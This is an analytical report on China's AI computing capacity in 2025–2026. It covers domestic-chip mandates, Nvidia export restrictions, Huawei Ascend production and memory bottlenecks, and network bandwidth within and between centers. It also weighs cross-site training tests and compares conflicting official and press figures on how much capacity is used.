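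By late 2025, pressure to use domestic chips had grown. In *China's AI compute centers*, an analysis for the consultancy Sinolytics, Tao (2025) wrote that three hub regions, Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, reportedly offered large facilities electricity subsidies of up to 50 percent if they used domestic chips. According to Tao, new guidelines then required domestic chips in any data center that receives government support, and owners of unfinished projects had to replace foreign chips already installed.

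Tao names no document, so it is unclear what counts as government support and whether the rule would cover a private center with a cheap electricity contract. If officials enforce the rule, state-backed centers that open from 2026 on will contain only domestic chips, and older ones will hold a shrinking stock of Nvidia cards.

News reports in 2026 also described a computing plan, not a law, worth about $295 billion with an 80 percent domestic share. If the 80 percent refers to spending and half of that money buys chips at $20,000 each, the plan would need about 5.9 million chips, nearly four times the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The plan would have to run for several years, or other Chinese makers would have to grow quickly.

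### What happened to Nvidia's sales

The United States published rules restricting exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. Nvidia then developed the H20. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a license for the H20. It relented in July, but China in effect blocked the sales from about August, according to The Business Times' *China’s customs agents are told Nvidia’s H200 chips not permitted*. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the company's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen to zero. It had been about 90 percent before the export controls.

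The faster H200 met the same resistance. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) describes the American rule, published in the Federal Register on 15 January 2026. US officials would consider export applications case by case, provided that the chips passed independent testing in the United States and shipments to China stayed below half the number sold to American customers. That same week, Chinese officials told customs agents that H200s were not permitted and told technology companies to buy them only when necessary. They published no regulation and gave no reasons, but one person briefed on the matter told Reuters that it was "basically a ban for now".

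The ban later loosened slightly. Several large internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s in 2026, according to sources in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. The technology publication The Information had reported in July that officials might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total, all for training, and that they wanted companies to favor Chinese chips for inference. This suggests the officials, too, think Chinese chips are further behind in training than in inference.

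About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so that stockpile has about two-thirds of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026. Whether the chips will enter the mainland is uncertain. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of this generation to China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. She did not explain the decision. Sales had reached $2.4 billion in the previous quarter.

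ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million Nvidia RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards as substitutes, which are less powerful but comply with the American rules. All the buyers named in these reports are private companies. Even if China lets in the H200s, the domestic-only rule would keep those chips out of new state-backed centers.

### How many chips Huawei can supply

State-backed centers therefore depend mainly on Huawei. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from about 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips have the combined computing power of about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4 percent of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia will ship. At the high end of Epoch AI's range, the share is still only 6 percent.

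The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* gives a similar result. It estimates that even if Huawei makes 2 million chips in 2026, which the think tank considers very aggressive, their combined computing power would be about 4 percent of Nvidia's. Both estimates could still be wrong, but the gap is so wide that a moderate error in the estimate of Huawei's output wouldn't change the conclusion.

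Memory is the main bottleneck in China's production of AI chips. According to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend processor dies (the pieces of silicon that calculate) a year if it devoted all its advanced production to them. But a fast AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and China's leading memory manufacturer, CXMT, has only begun to make it in volume. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before American export controls took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026.

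The shortage determines which chips a center can buy. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 output will be 750,000 950PRs with the slower memory, 430,000 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled HBM, and 320,000 950DTs, of which 240,000 will use Chinese HBM and the rest smuggled HBM. Half of Huawei's output this year is therefore the 950PR, a chip for the prefill stage of inference. The 910C has the best specifications of the three for training, but it depends on foreign memory that is running out. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

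Even so, Huawei could make enough chips for one very large cluster. A 100-day frontier run needs 190 EFLOPS, the peak speed of roughly 250,000 910Cs. That is less than two-thirds of the 910Cs in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026. But someone would have to collect those chips in one place, and Blablová and Rahman note that dozens of Chinese developers compete for the supply. Huawei already supplies customers with much smaller needs, including those who want the chips for inference.

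### Checking the official total

The National Data Administration's total for the end of 2025, 1,590 EFLOPS, corresponds to about 1.6 million H100s on paper. Epoch AI's figures for the same date imply a lower total for Chinese companies, a little over 1 million H100-equivalents. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that these companies owned just over 5 percent of the computing power of the world's leading AI chips, and Epoch AI's world total was about 20 million H100-equivalents.

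Numerical precision doesn't explain the difference. Epoch AI compares chips at 8 bits, while the administration has stated its more recent totals at 16 bits. But most of these chips run about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, as does the H100, so their speed relative to an H100 hardly changes. A 910C counts as 0.77 of an H100 in ChinaTalk's 8-bit conversion and 0.76 at 16 bits.

Differences in scope explain more of the gap between the estimates. Epoch AI's ownership figure excludes smuggled chips. *Diversion and resale* (2026), also from Epoch AI, gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents for these, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The ownership figure also covers only chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, while ChinaTalk attributes about 200,000 to the other Chinese makers.

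| Estimate for about the end of 2025 | Million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Official total | 1.6 |
| Epoch AI, without smuggled chips | a little over 1 |
| Epoch AI, plus smuggled chips and smaller Chinese makers | about 1.9 |
| ChinaTalk, chips inside China | 1.8 |

With these additions, the independent estimates are somewhat higher than the official total. This could be because some chips were still in warehouses or belonged to owners who don't report to the government. Epoch AI notes that weeks or months can pass between a chip's delivery and its first use. The official total could also be inflated relative to the estimates if officials count older or consumer cards that the researchers omit, or add up brochure speeds that assume many of the numbers in a calculation are zero. That assumption can double a chip's stated speed.

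Customs data support the same conclusion. According to a summary in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 10 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China, including Chinese-made chips. If that share held at the end of 2025, China had about 2 million H100-equivalents. The official figure for that date is therefore credible as a total of peak speeds. It doesn't include the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, which ChinaTalk estimates at another million H100-equivalents.

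Growth in 2026 is harder to reconcile with the supply of chips. The administration's total rose by 860 EFLOPS in the first seven months, equal to about 870,000 H100s. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about that much in the whole year, and legal imports from Nvidia were small for most of the period. Chips from 2025 that were installed late, smuggled chips, and growing sales by other Chinese makers could each explain part of the difference. The administration may also have started counting existing centers it had missed, in which case the rise overstates how fast China is adding computing power.

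### How much useful work domestic clusters do

Even an accurate total of peak speeds would overstate domestic chips' performance if they reach a smaller share of their peak than foreign chips do. In July 2026 a chip-company manager told the Economic Observer, a Chinese business newspaper, that domestic clusters deliver 55 to 65 percent of the effective output of foreign ones.

The manager's claim could refer to clusters with the same number of cards or to clusters with the same peak speed. With equal numbers of cards, it is plausible for the 910C, which has 76 percent of an H100's peak speed and would need about four-fifths of the H100's utilization to deliver 61 percent of its output. It can't hold for the 910B, which has only 38 percent of an H100's peak speed, unless that chip is used far more efficiently than the H100. The consequences are more serious if the manager meant clusters of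 equal peak speed, because a domestic cluster of 10 EFLOPS would then need about two months for a DeepSeek-V4-Pro run that takes 37 days on a foreign one.

A test by DeepSeek offers some support. Blablová and Rahman report that the 910C reached about 60 percent of an H100's performance. They apply that percentage to the H100's theoretical peak to get 593 TFLOPS, about 80 percent of the 910C's own peak. But in independent tests the H100 reached only 700 to 750 TFLOPS. If DeepSeek compared measured speeds, the 910C reached 420 to 450 TFLOPS, less than 60 percent of its peak. The test also compared individual chips, and a large cluster loses further time to communication and faults.

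Software is one reason for the lower output. Developers program Nvidia chips with CUDA, a software platform refined over many years of use. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is newer, and developers complain of crashes and poor documentation. Huawei has sent engineers to large customers to help them adapt their programs. A local center that rents cards to many small companies can't count on such help, so its output could fall well below that of Huawei's best customers.

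The manager's range is therefore a reasonable rough estimate for good domestic hardware, but weak evidence about the average center. It comes from one person in an industry with an interest in the answer, and no published test accompanies it. If peak speeds were equal, the range would imply an MFU of 17 to 20 percent on domestic chips, compared with 30 percent on a well-run foreign cluster.

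## How are the chips connected, within a center and between centers?

A card in a Chinese AI center can send data over three levels of network. The fastest links connect cards inside one server or supernode and carry roughly 200 to 400 gigabytes a second (GB/s) per card. A second network joins servers into a cluster and carries about 25 to 50 GB/s per card. The third level is long-distance lines between centers. The fastest lines now in trials carry 100 GB/s, shared among all the cards at each end.

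Developers have to split a training run to fit these speeds. Tensor and expert parallelism belong on the fastest links, while pipeline and data parallelism can use the network between servers. Only the methods that send the least data are practical between cities.

### Links inside a server

Most AI servers hold eight cards, which Nvidia connects with NVLink and Huawei with HCCS. The table compares an Ascend 910B server with an Nvidia server of the same period and with Huawei's later supernode, the CloudMatrix384. All speeds are for one direction. Some sources add both directions together, which doubles the figures.

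| System | Cards on the fastest links | Fastest links, per card (GB/s) | Cluster network, per card (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B server | 8 | about 196 | about 25 |
| Nvidia H800 server | 8 | 200 | 50 |
| CloudMatrix384 | 384 | 392 | 50 |

The supernode's figures come from *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Huawei and the AI company SiliconFlow. HKUST, a university in Hong Kong, lists eight network ports of 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) a second on each eight-card H800 server. *SMC-AI* (2026) describes an Nvidia cluster, probably of H800s, whose NVLink connections carry 400 gigabytes a second, counting both directions.

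Nvidia's unrestricted cards of that generation have 18 links with a combined speed of 450 GB/s each way, according to *Scalable and Efficient Intra- and Inter-node Interconnection Networks for Post-Exascale Supercomputers* (2025). The H800's links are slower, with a combined speed about the same as the 910B's.

The 910B's figures are less certain. Huawei has never published chip-level specifications for it, according to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), and published link speeds range from 64 to 392 GB/s. Huawei staff gave the lowest figure in *MindVL* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which states that the 910B has no NVLink and relies on 64 GB/s PCIe, the standard connection between components inside a server.

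Huawei's *Atlas 200T A2 Box16/Atlas 200I A2 Box16 Heterogeneous Subrack* contradicts this. It covers equipment of the A2 generation, which uses the 910B, and describes 16 cards in two HCCS groups of eight. The cards therefore have dedicated links, and 64 GB/s is probably the speed of the PCIe connection alone. Chen and colleagues also list 600 GB/s for the H800's NVLink, while *SMC-AI* lists 400, so the link speeds in their table are doubtful. TechInsights, a chip analysis firm, gives another low figure, three HCCS ports of 30 GB/s each, but that is for the original Ascend 910, an older chip.

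The Huawei document doesn't list a speed, so the 392 GB/s figure comes from outside estimates. The best evidence for it comes from the newer 910C, which combines two pieces of silicon, each about as fast as a 910B. Zuo and colleagues report that each piece has seven links that together carry 196 GB/s each way, or 392 GB/s in total. If the 910B has the same links, the outside estimate is right but adds both directions together. Seven links would also be just enough to connect each card directly to the seven others in its server.

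The 910B's network speed of 25 GB/s is less well supported because it comes from an unofficial specification table, EvoKernel's *昇腾 910B*. But it matches the speed of the network port on each half of a 910C, and Huawei's setup guide, *使用MindCluster Ascend Deployer配置*, confirms that an eight-card A2 training server has eight such ports.

### What a supernode changes

The CloudMatrix384 extends the fastest links from eight cards to 384. It consists of 48 servers with eight 910Cs each and fills 16 racks, four of which hold only switches. Its combined peak speed is about 0.29 EFLOPS.

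The switches form two tiers. Each server contains seven first-tier switch chips, each connected to 16 second-tier chips. Every second-tier chip has 48 ports, one for each server. Together, the connections leaving a server can carry 3,136 GB/s, which is as much as its eight cards can send, so the cards don't have to compete for bandwidth even if they all send data to other servers at once. By contrast, *Scalable and Efficient Intra- and Inter-node Interconnection Networks for Post-Exascale Supercomputers* models an Nvidia network in which a first-tier switch has only half as much capacity toward the second tier as toward the cards.

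Huawei's measurements suggest that the design works. One of the two dies in a 910C could read data from another server at 164 GB/s, compared with 167 GB/s within its own server. A small read took 1.9 microseconds between servers, up from 1.2 within one. Developers can therefore spread tensor or expert parallelism over the whole supernode instead of keeping it inside one server, which is especially useful for mixture-of-experts models.

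CAICT says the supernode increases bandwidth between servers 15-fold. The increase over the 910C's own cluster network is only about eightfold. The 15-fold figure makes sense if CAICT compared the supernode with 910B servers, whose ports carry about 25 GB/s.

One supernode is still too small for a large training run. Training a competitive Chinese model in 100 days takes 1.3 to 14 EFLOPS, or about 5 to 49 supernodes, and traffic between supernodes has to use the slower network. Huawei Cloud's *MatrixLink Network* describes the same hierarchy, with a "scale-up" network inside each supernode, a "scale-out" network between supernodes and a third network for general traffic.

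Newer designs are much larger. The Chinese equipment maker ZTE has proposed supernodes of up to 2,048 cards, according to CAICT. Huawei's next model, the Atlas 950, joins up to 8,192 cards in about 160 cabinets and reaches 8 EFLOPS at 8 bits, according to TechRadar's report on the product's presentation, *Huawei debuts its Atlas 950 AI SuperPoD at MWC 2026* (2026). That is about 4 EFLOPS at 16 bits, enough for one machine to train a competitive Chinese model. These systems don't help centers that already own 910B servers, because the fast switches are built into the newer servers.

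### The network between servers

Servers in a cluster usually communicate by remote direct memory access (RDMA). CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026) explains that RDMA lets one computer read another's memory directly, without involving the operating system, which reduces delay and frees the processors for other work. Huawei's clusters run RDMA over Ethernet, the most common type of data-center network. Many Nvidia clusters use InfiniBand, a separate network technology.

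The quality of this network determines how much speed a developer gains from each additional server. According to CAICT, well-built clusters keep more than 90 percent of the gain that perfect scaling would give. It cites the chipmaker Moore Threads, which reached 91 percent when training models with 70 to 130 billion parameters. ByteDance got a similar result when it quadrupled its number of cards. CAICT doesn't say how many cards Moore Threads used, so the two tests may have been at very different scales.

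Operators can also save money on the network, which a card count doesn't show. HKUST's H800 servers each have eight 400-gigabit ports, while *SMC-AI* reports only four per server for its Nvidia cluster. If the servers in that cluster also hold eight cards, each card has half as much network bandwidth. That would matter to a developer training a large model across hundreds of servers, but hardly to a company that rents out single servers.

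### Why one center may hold several clusters

A center with 2,000 cards may not have them all connected in one cluster. Local centers often buy equipment in batches as money arrives, and each batch tends to come with its own servers and switches. To connect two batches, the operator needs free ports on the existing switches or another tier of switches above them. Connecting them later is expensive if the original design didn't allow for it.

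The ports also differ between chip models. Huawei's server for the original Ascend 910 had eight cards and eight 100-gigabit ports, according to TechInsights. The 910B apparently has 200 gigabits per card and the 910C has 400. The grouping of cards inside the server varies too. Huawei's *Atlas training product* describes older servers with two separate groups of four cards. A job that needs four cards or fewer fails unless it fits within one group. In A2-generation equipment with 16 cards, the groups have eight cards each. Servers with the 910C hold eight cards in the CloudMatrix384 but four in the system described in *Ascend to Science* (2026).

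Even with a perfect network, a faster batch would have to wait for a slower one. Suppose a center owns 1,000 910Bs and 1,000 910Cs and gives every card the same share of each training step. The 910Cs finish in half the time and then sit idle until the 910Bs catch up. The center has 1.13 EFLOPS on paper but trains as if it had 0.75. Developers can give the faster cards more data, but they then have to tune the run for two kinds of card with different amounts of memory. (The 910B has 64 GB according to Chen and colleagues, not the 32 GB that Blablová and Rahman list.)

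Shandong Mobile, a provincial branch of China Mobile, has a pool of this kind. According to CAICT, it combines 720 Tiangai 100 cards and 304 newer Tiangai 150s, all made by Iluvatar, under one software platform. CAICT presents the pool as an inference facility, and mixing cards does little harm for inference because each request can go to whichever cards suit it. An official total would count all 1,024 cards, but a developer who wanted identical cards for a training run could use at most 720.

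### Why a mixed-chip pool can't simply run one training job

In pools with cards from several makers, another problem is that each maker has its own software. The table shows three of the layers that Chen and colleagues compare.

| Function | Nvidia | Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| Programming the chip | CUDA C | Ascend C |
| Operator library | cuDNN | aclNN |
| Communication between cards | NCCL | HCCL |

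An operator library contains ready-made programs for the calculations that models use most, such as multiplying matrices. A training program written for Nvidia cards calls Nvidia's library and won't run on Huawei's cards until someone adapts it. Chen and colleagues found that Huawei's library still lacked some of the less common operators and that popular training software such as Megatron-LM couldn't run directly on Ascend cards. One type of operator, convolution, was so slow that they replaced it with matrix multiplication. They were Huawei engineers working with Huawei's own chips, so a local center's customers would probably find the work harder.

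The communication libraries are another obstacle. NCCL combines the results from all the Nvidia cards at the end of each step, and HCCL does the same for Huawei's, but neither is built to include the other maker's cards. The fastest links don't connect different makers' cards either. The two kinds of card could exchange data between servers over ordinary Ethernet, but someone would have to write the software to coordinate them.

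Cards can differ in speed by much more than generations of Huawei cards do. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* lists two cards from the chipmaker Hygon, the K100 with a 16-bit peak of 24.5 TFLOPS and the K100-AI with 192. According to the same paper, the fast links on cards from MetaX, another Chinese maker, join only two or four cards, so a developer couldn't divide a model across them the same way as on an eight-card Huawei server.

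Differences in rounding seem to matter less. Chen and colleagues trained models on the same data with their own Ascend software and with software from the Nvidia ecosystem, and the models' scores on standard tests differed by no more than 1.5. They trained the models separately, so the comparison shows only that models can learn about equally well from the same data with either kind of software.

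A developer could train one model across Nvidia and Huawei centers, although Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power* concludes that combining them into a single seamless cloud is impossible. Each maker's cards would train complete copies of the model, and the two groups would exchange only the gradients, the numbers that indicate how to change each parameter. The faster group would get a larger share of every batch. But the developer would need a fast version of the training program for each maker's cards, and both versions would have to be reliable because a failure in either group would stop the other. That effort is unlikely to be worthwhile if the second group adds only a fifth to the total speed.

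Most operators are therefore better off managing a mixed pool as one resource but running each job on a single type of card. CAICT says the closed software is a barrier even to moving a model from one maker's chips to another's, because companies may have to rewrite much of their code.

### Two long-distance training tests

Joining two centers is similar to joining two groups of cards in a mixed pool. Each center trains its own copies of the model and exchanges gradients with the other over the line between them. CAICT's reasons for trying this are that a single site can run out of space or electricity, and that idle cards at separate sites might be useful together. A related arrangement puts the data in one center and the cards in another, so an owner can keep sensitive data on its own premises.

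China Unicom used its computing center in Lingang, a district of Shanghai, to test training a large model across separate sites. CAICT reports that the test spanned 300 kilometers and achieved more than 95 percent of the computing power of a single cluster. The bandwidth within the sites was over 16 times the bandwidth between them.

China Mobile ran the other test at its Luquan center in Hebei with the network equipment maker H3C and the optical component maker Lumentum. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model across centers connected by 800-gigabit Ethernet and reported more than 98 percent efficiency. The new equipment reduced the cost per bit by 40 percent, power use by 35 percent and the delay at each network node by 20 percent. CAICT calls the test the industry's first of its kind on a working network.

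CAICT doesn't say how many cards either test used or who measured the results. It also omits the size of China Unicom's model and the distance in Hebei. The carriers and their suppliers had an interest in good results. CAICT itself promotes the Lingang center as a model project, and it mentions no independent check. Both percentages appear to measure speed, and CAICT doesn't report whether the models were as good as ones trained at a single site.

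The missing card counts make the results hard to interpret. A ratio of 16 to 1 could mean 64 Ascend 910Bs sharing one 800-gigabit line, or 1,024 sharing 16 such lines. The smaller setup would be a laboratory demonstration, while the larger one would be useful for training mid-sized models.

### When a long-distance line is fast enough

The number of cards at a site matters because adding cards doesn't shorten the time the site needs to send its gradients. The cards first add up their gradients, so the site sends the same amount of data whether it has a hundred cards or ten thousand. For a 70-billion-parameter model with 16-bit (two-byte) gradients, that amount is 140 GB, which takes 1.4 seconds to send over an 800-gigabit-per-second (100 GB/s) line.

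Suppose each step processes 4 million tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, the step takes 1.68 × 10¹⁸ operations. With 1 EFLOPS across the two sites and an MFU of 30 percent, it lasts 5.6 seconds. The gradients become available gradually during the last two-thirds of the step, or about 3.7 seconds, so the sites can send the first ones while the cards calculate the rest. The exchange then adds almost no time to the step.

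At 10 EFLOPS, the same step lasts only 0.56 seconds, but the exchange still takes 1.4. The cards would then spend about two-thirds of their time waiting. There are several ways around this:

- **Larger batches.** Processing 40 million tokens per step would bring the step back to 5.6 seconds, if the model still learns well from batches that large.
- **Less frequent exchanges.** Each site could take ten steps alone before averaging its results with the other site's. The copies would drift apart in the meantime, which can make the model worse.
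- **More lines.** Four 800-gigabit lines would be enough to hide the exchange. This avoids any loss in learning, but the operator has to pay for the lines.

With one line and 4 million tokens per step, the limit for the two sites is about 2.7 EFLOPS, or roughly 3,500 Model 910C chips. China Mobile's 98 percent figure is therefore plausible for any test up to that size, provided the engineers overlapped the exchange with the calculation. Without the overlap, a step would have to last over a minute to keep the loss below 2 percent. The two sites together could then have had only about 0.08 EFLOPS, or around 110 of the chips.

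Mixture-of-experts models are harder to train across sites. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses only 49 billion parameters for each token, but training updates all 1.6 trillion. At 16 bits each, its gradients would total 3.2 terabytes and take 32 seconds to send over an 800-gigabit line, while computing a step of 4 million tokens would take only 3.9 seconds at 1 EFLOPS. To keep the exchange from delaying training, the developer would need about 49 million tokens per step at 1 EFLOPS and ten times as many at 10 EFLOPS. A successful test with a 70-billion-parameter model, especially one that uses all its parameters for every token, is therefore weak evidence that the largest Chinese models can be trained across sites.

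The delay caused by distance is a smaller problem. Light takes about 1.5 milliseconds to travel through 300 kilometers of fiber, which is hundreds of times the delay inside a supernode but negligible in a training step of several seconds. The official goal for delays between national hubs is 20 milliseconds. CAICT considers this largely achieved, while Tom's Hardware reports that many western centers miss it. Either way, a center that exchanges gradients once per step could tolerate the delay.

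Long lines make it harder to transmit data without loss. On a 300-kilometer, 800-gigabit line, the sender transmits about 300 megabytes before it receives confirmation that the first data arrived. Ordinary RDMA equipment is designed for distances within a building, where far less data is in transit at any moment. The carriers therefore need switches with larger buffers or software that handles losses better. China Unicom's test is evidence that engineers can solve this problem over 300 kilometers, though many western hubs are more than 1,000 kilometers from the coast.

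### Joining many small centers

The two tests make it plausible that a carrier could train one model across two well-equipped sites that use the same chips and have a fast line between them. Pooling dozens of local centers would be harder, because they have different owners and often different chips, and few are likely to have an 800-gigabit line reserved for training.

CAICT reports that the computing platform in Wuxi, near Shanghai, combines 20 centers with a total of 3,555 PFLOPS, an average of 178 each. On paper, the total is enough to train a competitive Chinese model. Suppose all 20 centers had the same chips and an 800-gigabit-per-second line each. With an efficient method of combining gradients, each center would send about 266 GB per step for a 70-billion-parameter model, which would take 2.7 seconds. The calculation for a step of 4 million tokens would take only 1.6 seconds, so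 the chips would do useful work about half the time. Batches of 10 million tokens would solve this, but a fault at any center could still stop the other 19.

The operator would need all of these lines and every owner's cooperation to match the peak speed of about 4,700 Ascend 910Cs. A single new center could house that many chips in one building.

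## How much of the capacity is in use?

In July 2026 MIIT put the rack utilization rate of China's computing facilities at 71.4 percent. The best-known figure in the foreign press, from March 2025, was that up to 80 percent of the country's newly built computing capacity was unused. The two figures cover different facilities at different times and probably measure different things, so they may not conflict. Neither gives the share of AI cards that are working at a given moment.

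### Four measures of use

"Utilization" can mean at least four things. The rack occupancy rate is the share of a facility's racks that hold equipment, whether or not anyone uses it. The rental rate is the share of installed computing capacity that customers have contracted. Busy time is the share of hours in which the cards are running a job. MFU measures how efficiently the cards work during a training run.

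In Wallstreetcn's *The Hidden World of China's Computing Power* (2025), Liu Jingqian, who leads China Telecom's large-model team, said suppliers make their few big customers sign long leases whether or not they need the capacity. These leases raise a center's rental rate but don't necessarily increase the time its hardware is busy, so a center can do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

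The type of contract also affects how closely rental figures match actual use. CAICT surveyed telecom carriers, local state companies and private providers, and found that they usually quote prices for pre-training per server per month, and for fine-tuning and inference per card per hour. An operator can count a server on a monthly contract as rented even while it sits idle. Hourly rental follows actual use more closely, but demand for it is uneven; Liu called many inference applications "tidal".

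Even the share of time that a center's cards are busy can overstate how much of its capacity is in use. Nvidia's standard monitoring tool counts a card as busy whenever any program is running on it, including one that uses only a small part of the chip.

Each of the four rates applies to what remains after the previous one, so we multiply them. The table uses a hypothetical center designed for 1,000 PFLOPS.

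| Stage | Rate | PFLOPS remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Design capacity | | 1,000 |
| Racks filled | 71% | 710 |
| Cards rented | 50% | 355 |
| Cards busy, averaged over time | 60% | 213 |
| Useful arithmetic (MFU) | 35% | 75 |

The center does useful work at about 7.5 percent of its design capacity. Its owner could truthfully advertise a utilization rate of 71 percent. A critic could just as truthfully say that nearly 80 percent of the center is unused, because on average only 213 of the 1,000 PFLOPS are busy. (The example assumes that every rack would hold the same amount of computing power, which is rarely true in practice.)

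MFU differs from the other rates because no center can bring it close to 100 percent, so an MFU of 35 percent is not a sign of idleness. At that MFU, the hypothetical center would deliver 350 PFLOPS if it were full, rented out and busy around the clock. Its 75 PFLOPS are therefore about a fifth of what it could realistically achieve.

One of the most prominent Chinese estimates of utilization is too ambiguous to count as evidence that centers were idle, because it could refer to either MFU or busy time. Wu Hequan, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, said that the country's utilization rate was "only 30%". Wallstreetcn quotes him right after a report that OpenAI reached an MFU of 32% to 36% when it trained GPT-4. If Wu also meant MFU, Chinese clusters were nearly as efficient as OpenAI's, and his figure doesn't measure how many centers were idle. If he meant busy time, the average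 card was idle for 70% of the day. The article's reasons for the low rate include waiting time within training jobs, which lowers MFU, and servers on standby because their owners misjudged demand, which lowers busy time.

### What the ministry's 71.4 percent covers

MIIT's figure is the rack occupancy rate at the end of June 2026. According to CCTV News, it covers computing facilities nationwide, so it includes the general-purpose data centers that store files and run websites as well as the AI centers. CAICT reported that China had 10.85 million standard racks in service in mid-2025. At 71.4 percent occupancy, about 3.1 million of them would be empty.

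MIIT's national average is consistent with very low occupancy in AI centers. If AI centers had a tenth of all racks and had filled only 30 percent of them, the other facilities would need only 76 percent occupancy to produce that average. It is also consistent with full AI centers and emptier ordinary ones.

Sources give conflicting accounts of the government's 60 percent target. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough*, a commentary from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes a requirement that all data centers reach at least 60 percent utilization and a ban on new large centers in cities where existing ones operate below 50 percent. Sixth Tone describes the 60 percent as the share of the country's data centers that planners wanted online by the end of the year.

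The 50 percent threshold is probably a rack occupancy rate, since the 2023 action plan applied the same threshold to racks. The 60 percent target probably uses the same measure. If so, China as a whole had met the target by mid-2026, but that doesn't mean its AI cards were being used more.

### Where "80 percent unused" came from

Reports of idle AI centers predate the 80 percent figure. Data Center Knowledge's *China’s Hectic AI Rollout Has Left Data Centers Idling* (September 2024) summarized investigations by Chinese media, which found that companies had built too much capacity, overestimated demand and lacked the skills for complex AI work. The Chinese technology outlet 36Kr followed with a report that December.

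The 80 percent figure became widely known outside China in March 2025 through an article by Caiwei Chen in MIT Technology Review. Chen interviewed contractors, project managers and an executive at a company that sells AI servers. They described empty buildings and struggling owners, but the figure came from Chinese news outlets, including 36Kr, and not from her interviews. AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) and other summaries then repeated it without adding evidence.

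"Up to 80 percent" is the top of a range, and "newly built" leaves out everything that was already in service. "Unused" could mean that the cards had no customers, were switched off, or had never been installed, and uninstalled cards don't raise the rack occupancy rate. Wang Wei, chief technology officer of the cloud software company ZStack, told Wallstreetcn that many cards were still in their boxes after the market cooled in 2024.

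Many of the centers had only just opened. According to Wallstreetcn, China had more than 250 intelligent computing centers built or under construction by mid-2024, and there were 791 related tenders in the first half of that year, about five times as many as a year earlier. AIwire reports that developers had completed at least 150 of the more than 500 projects announced by 2024. New centers need time to find customers, so a survey of them during a building boom will find a lot of empty capacity. That would explain part of the 80 percent, but not why some owners were already trying to sell below market rates.

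Some early centers were also far too small for their intended use, according to Hong Rui, co-founder of the computing company Turing New Intelligent Computing. He said they had only a few dozen to a couple of hundred machines, though their owners had chosen equipment for pre-training large models. At eight cards per machine, 200 machines hold 1,600 cards, while Hong's potential customers often wanted over 10,000 in one pool. He considered pre-training capacity scarce even while small pools stood idle.

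The 80 percent figure is therefore believable for the worst-affected new centers in late 2024 and early 2025, especially small ones. It is weak evidence about new centers as a whole and no evidence of how much of the country's total capacity is in use.

### The estimate of 20 to 30 percent

Four anonymous sources told Reuters in July 2025 that utilization rates were around 20 to 30 percent (Malay Mail, 2025). This seems to confirm the earlier figure of 80 percent unused. But the article doesn't define "utilisation", and the sources may have been repeating an estimate already circulating in the industry. Because they were anonymous, outsiders can't judge how many centers they knew about.

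The estimate also isn't limited to AI centers, since the article covers data centers for computing in general. Chen Yili, an engineer at CAICT, said MIIT had licensed at least 7,000 computing centers. Most of these can't be intelligent computing centers, because China had only a few hundred of those.

Later reports changed the meaning of the 20 to 30 percent figure. Tom's Hardware wrote that many centers were idle or running at "20% - 30% load", which describes how hard the machines were working, although the original rate was undefined. The Strategist wrote that rates at some western data centers were "as low as" 20 to 30 percent, which turned an estimate of the typical level into an estimate of the lowest. It also compared these rates with the official goal of 60 percent. If the goal refers to racks and the Reuters sources meant cards, the comparison exaggerates the shortfall.

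Reuters found firmer evidence in government procurement documents, which showed that officials and state bodies had canceled over 100 data-center projects in the previous 18 months, compared with 11 in all of 2023. The cancellations are good evidence that local governments had begun to doubt their returns, because abandoning a project publicly is embarrassing. Yet state investment in such centers rose from over 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024, and reached another 12.4 billion by July 2025. Much of the capacity in mid-2025 was therefore less than a year old, which would have kept average utilization low even if the older centers were filling up.

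### Reports from 2026

The most specific reports of low use in 2026 come from Inner Mongolia. The Economic Observer published accounts of utilization there of under 50 percent in one case and about 30 percent in another. A mixed-chip pool was below 20 percent, which is the least surprising of the three rates because a single job can rarely use all of such a pool.

These cases matter because Inner Mongolia has about a seventh of the country's intelligent computing capacity. If only 30 percent of the region's capacity were in use, about 208 of its 297 EFLOPS would be idle, equal to a quarter of China's total in mid-2025. However, a few accounts aren't enough to establish a regional average. Huawei's Horinger site alone may hold more than a quarter of the region's capacity. If that site were 80 percent used and the rest of the region 30 percent, the regional average would be about 43 percent.

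In *从“中国云谷”迈向“世界算谷”*, an article on the National Bureau of Statistics website, Zheng and Mou (2026) praise the regional capital, Hohhot, for its cheap power and rapid growth. But they also write that the city still needs breakthroughs in using its computing power and scheduling it across regions. They don't give a utilization rate, but because they set out to promote the city, they had little reason to mention the problem unless it was well known.

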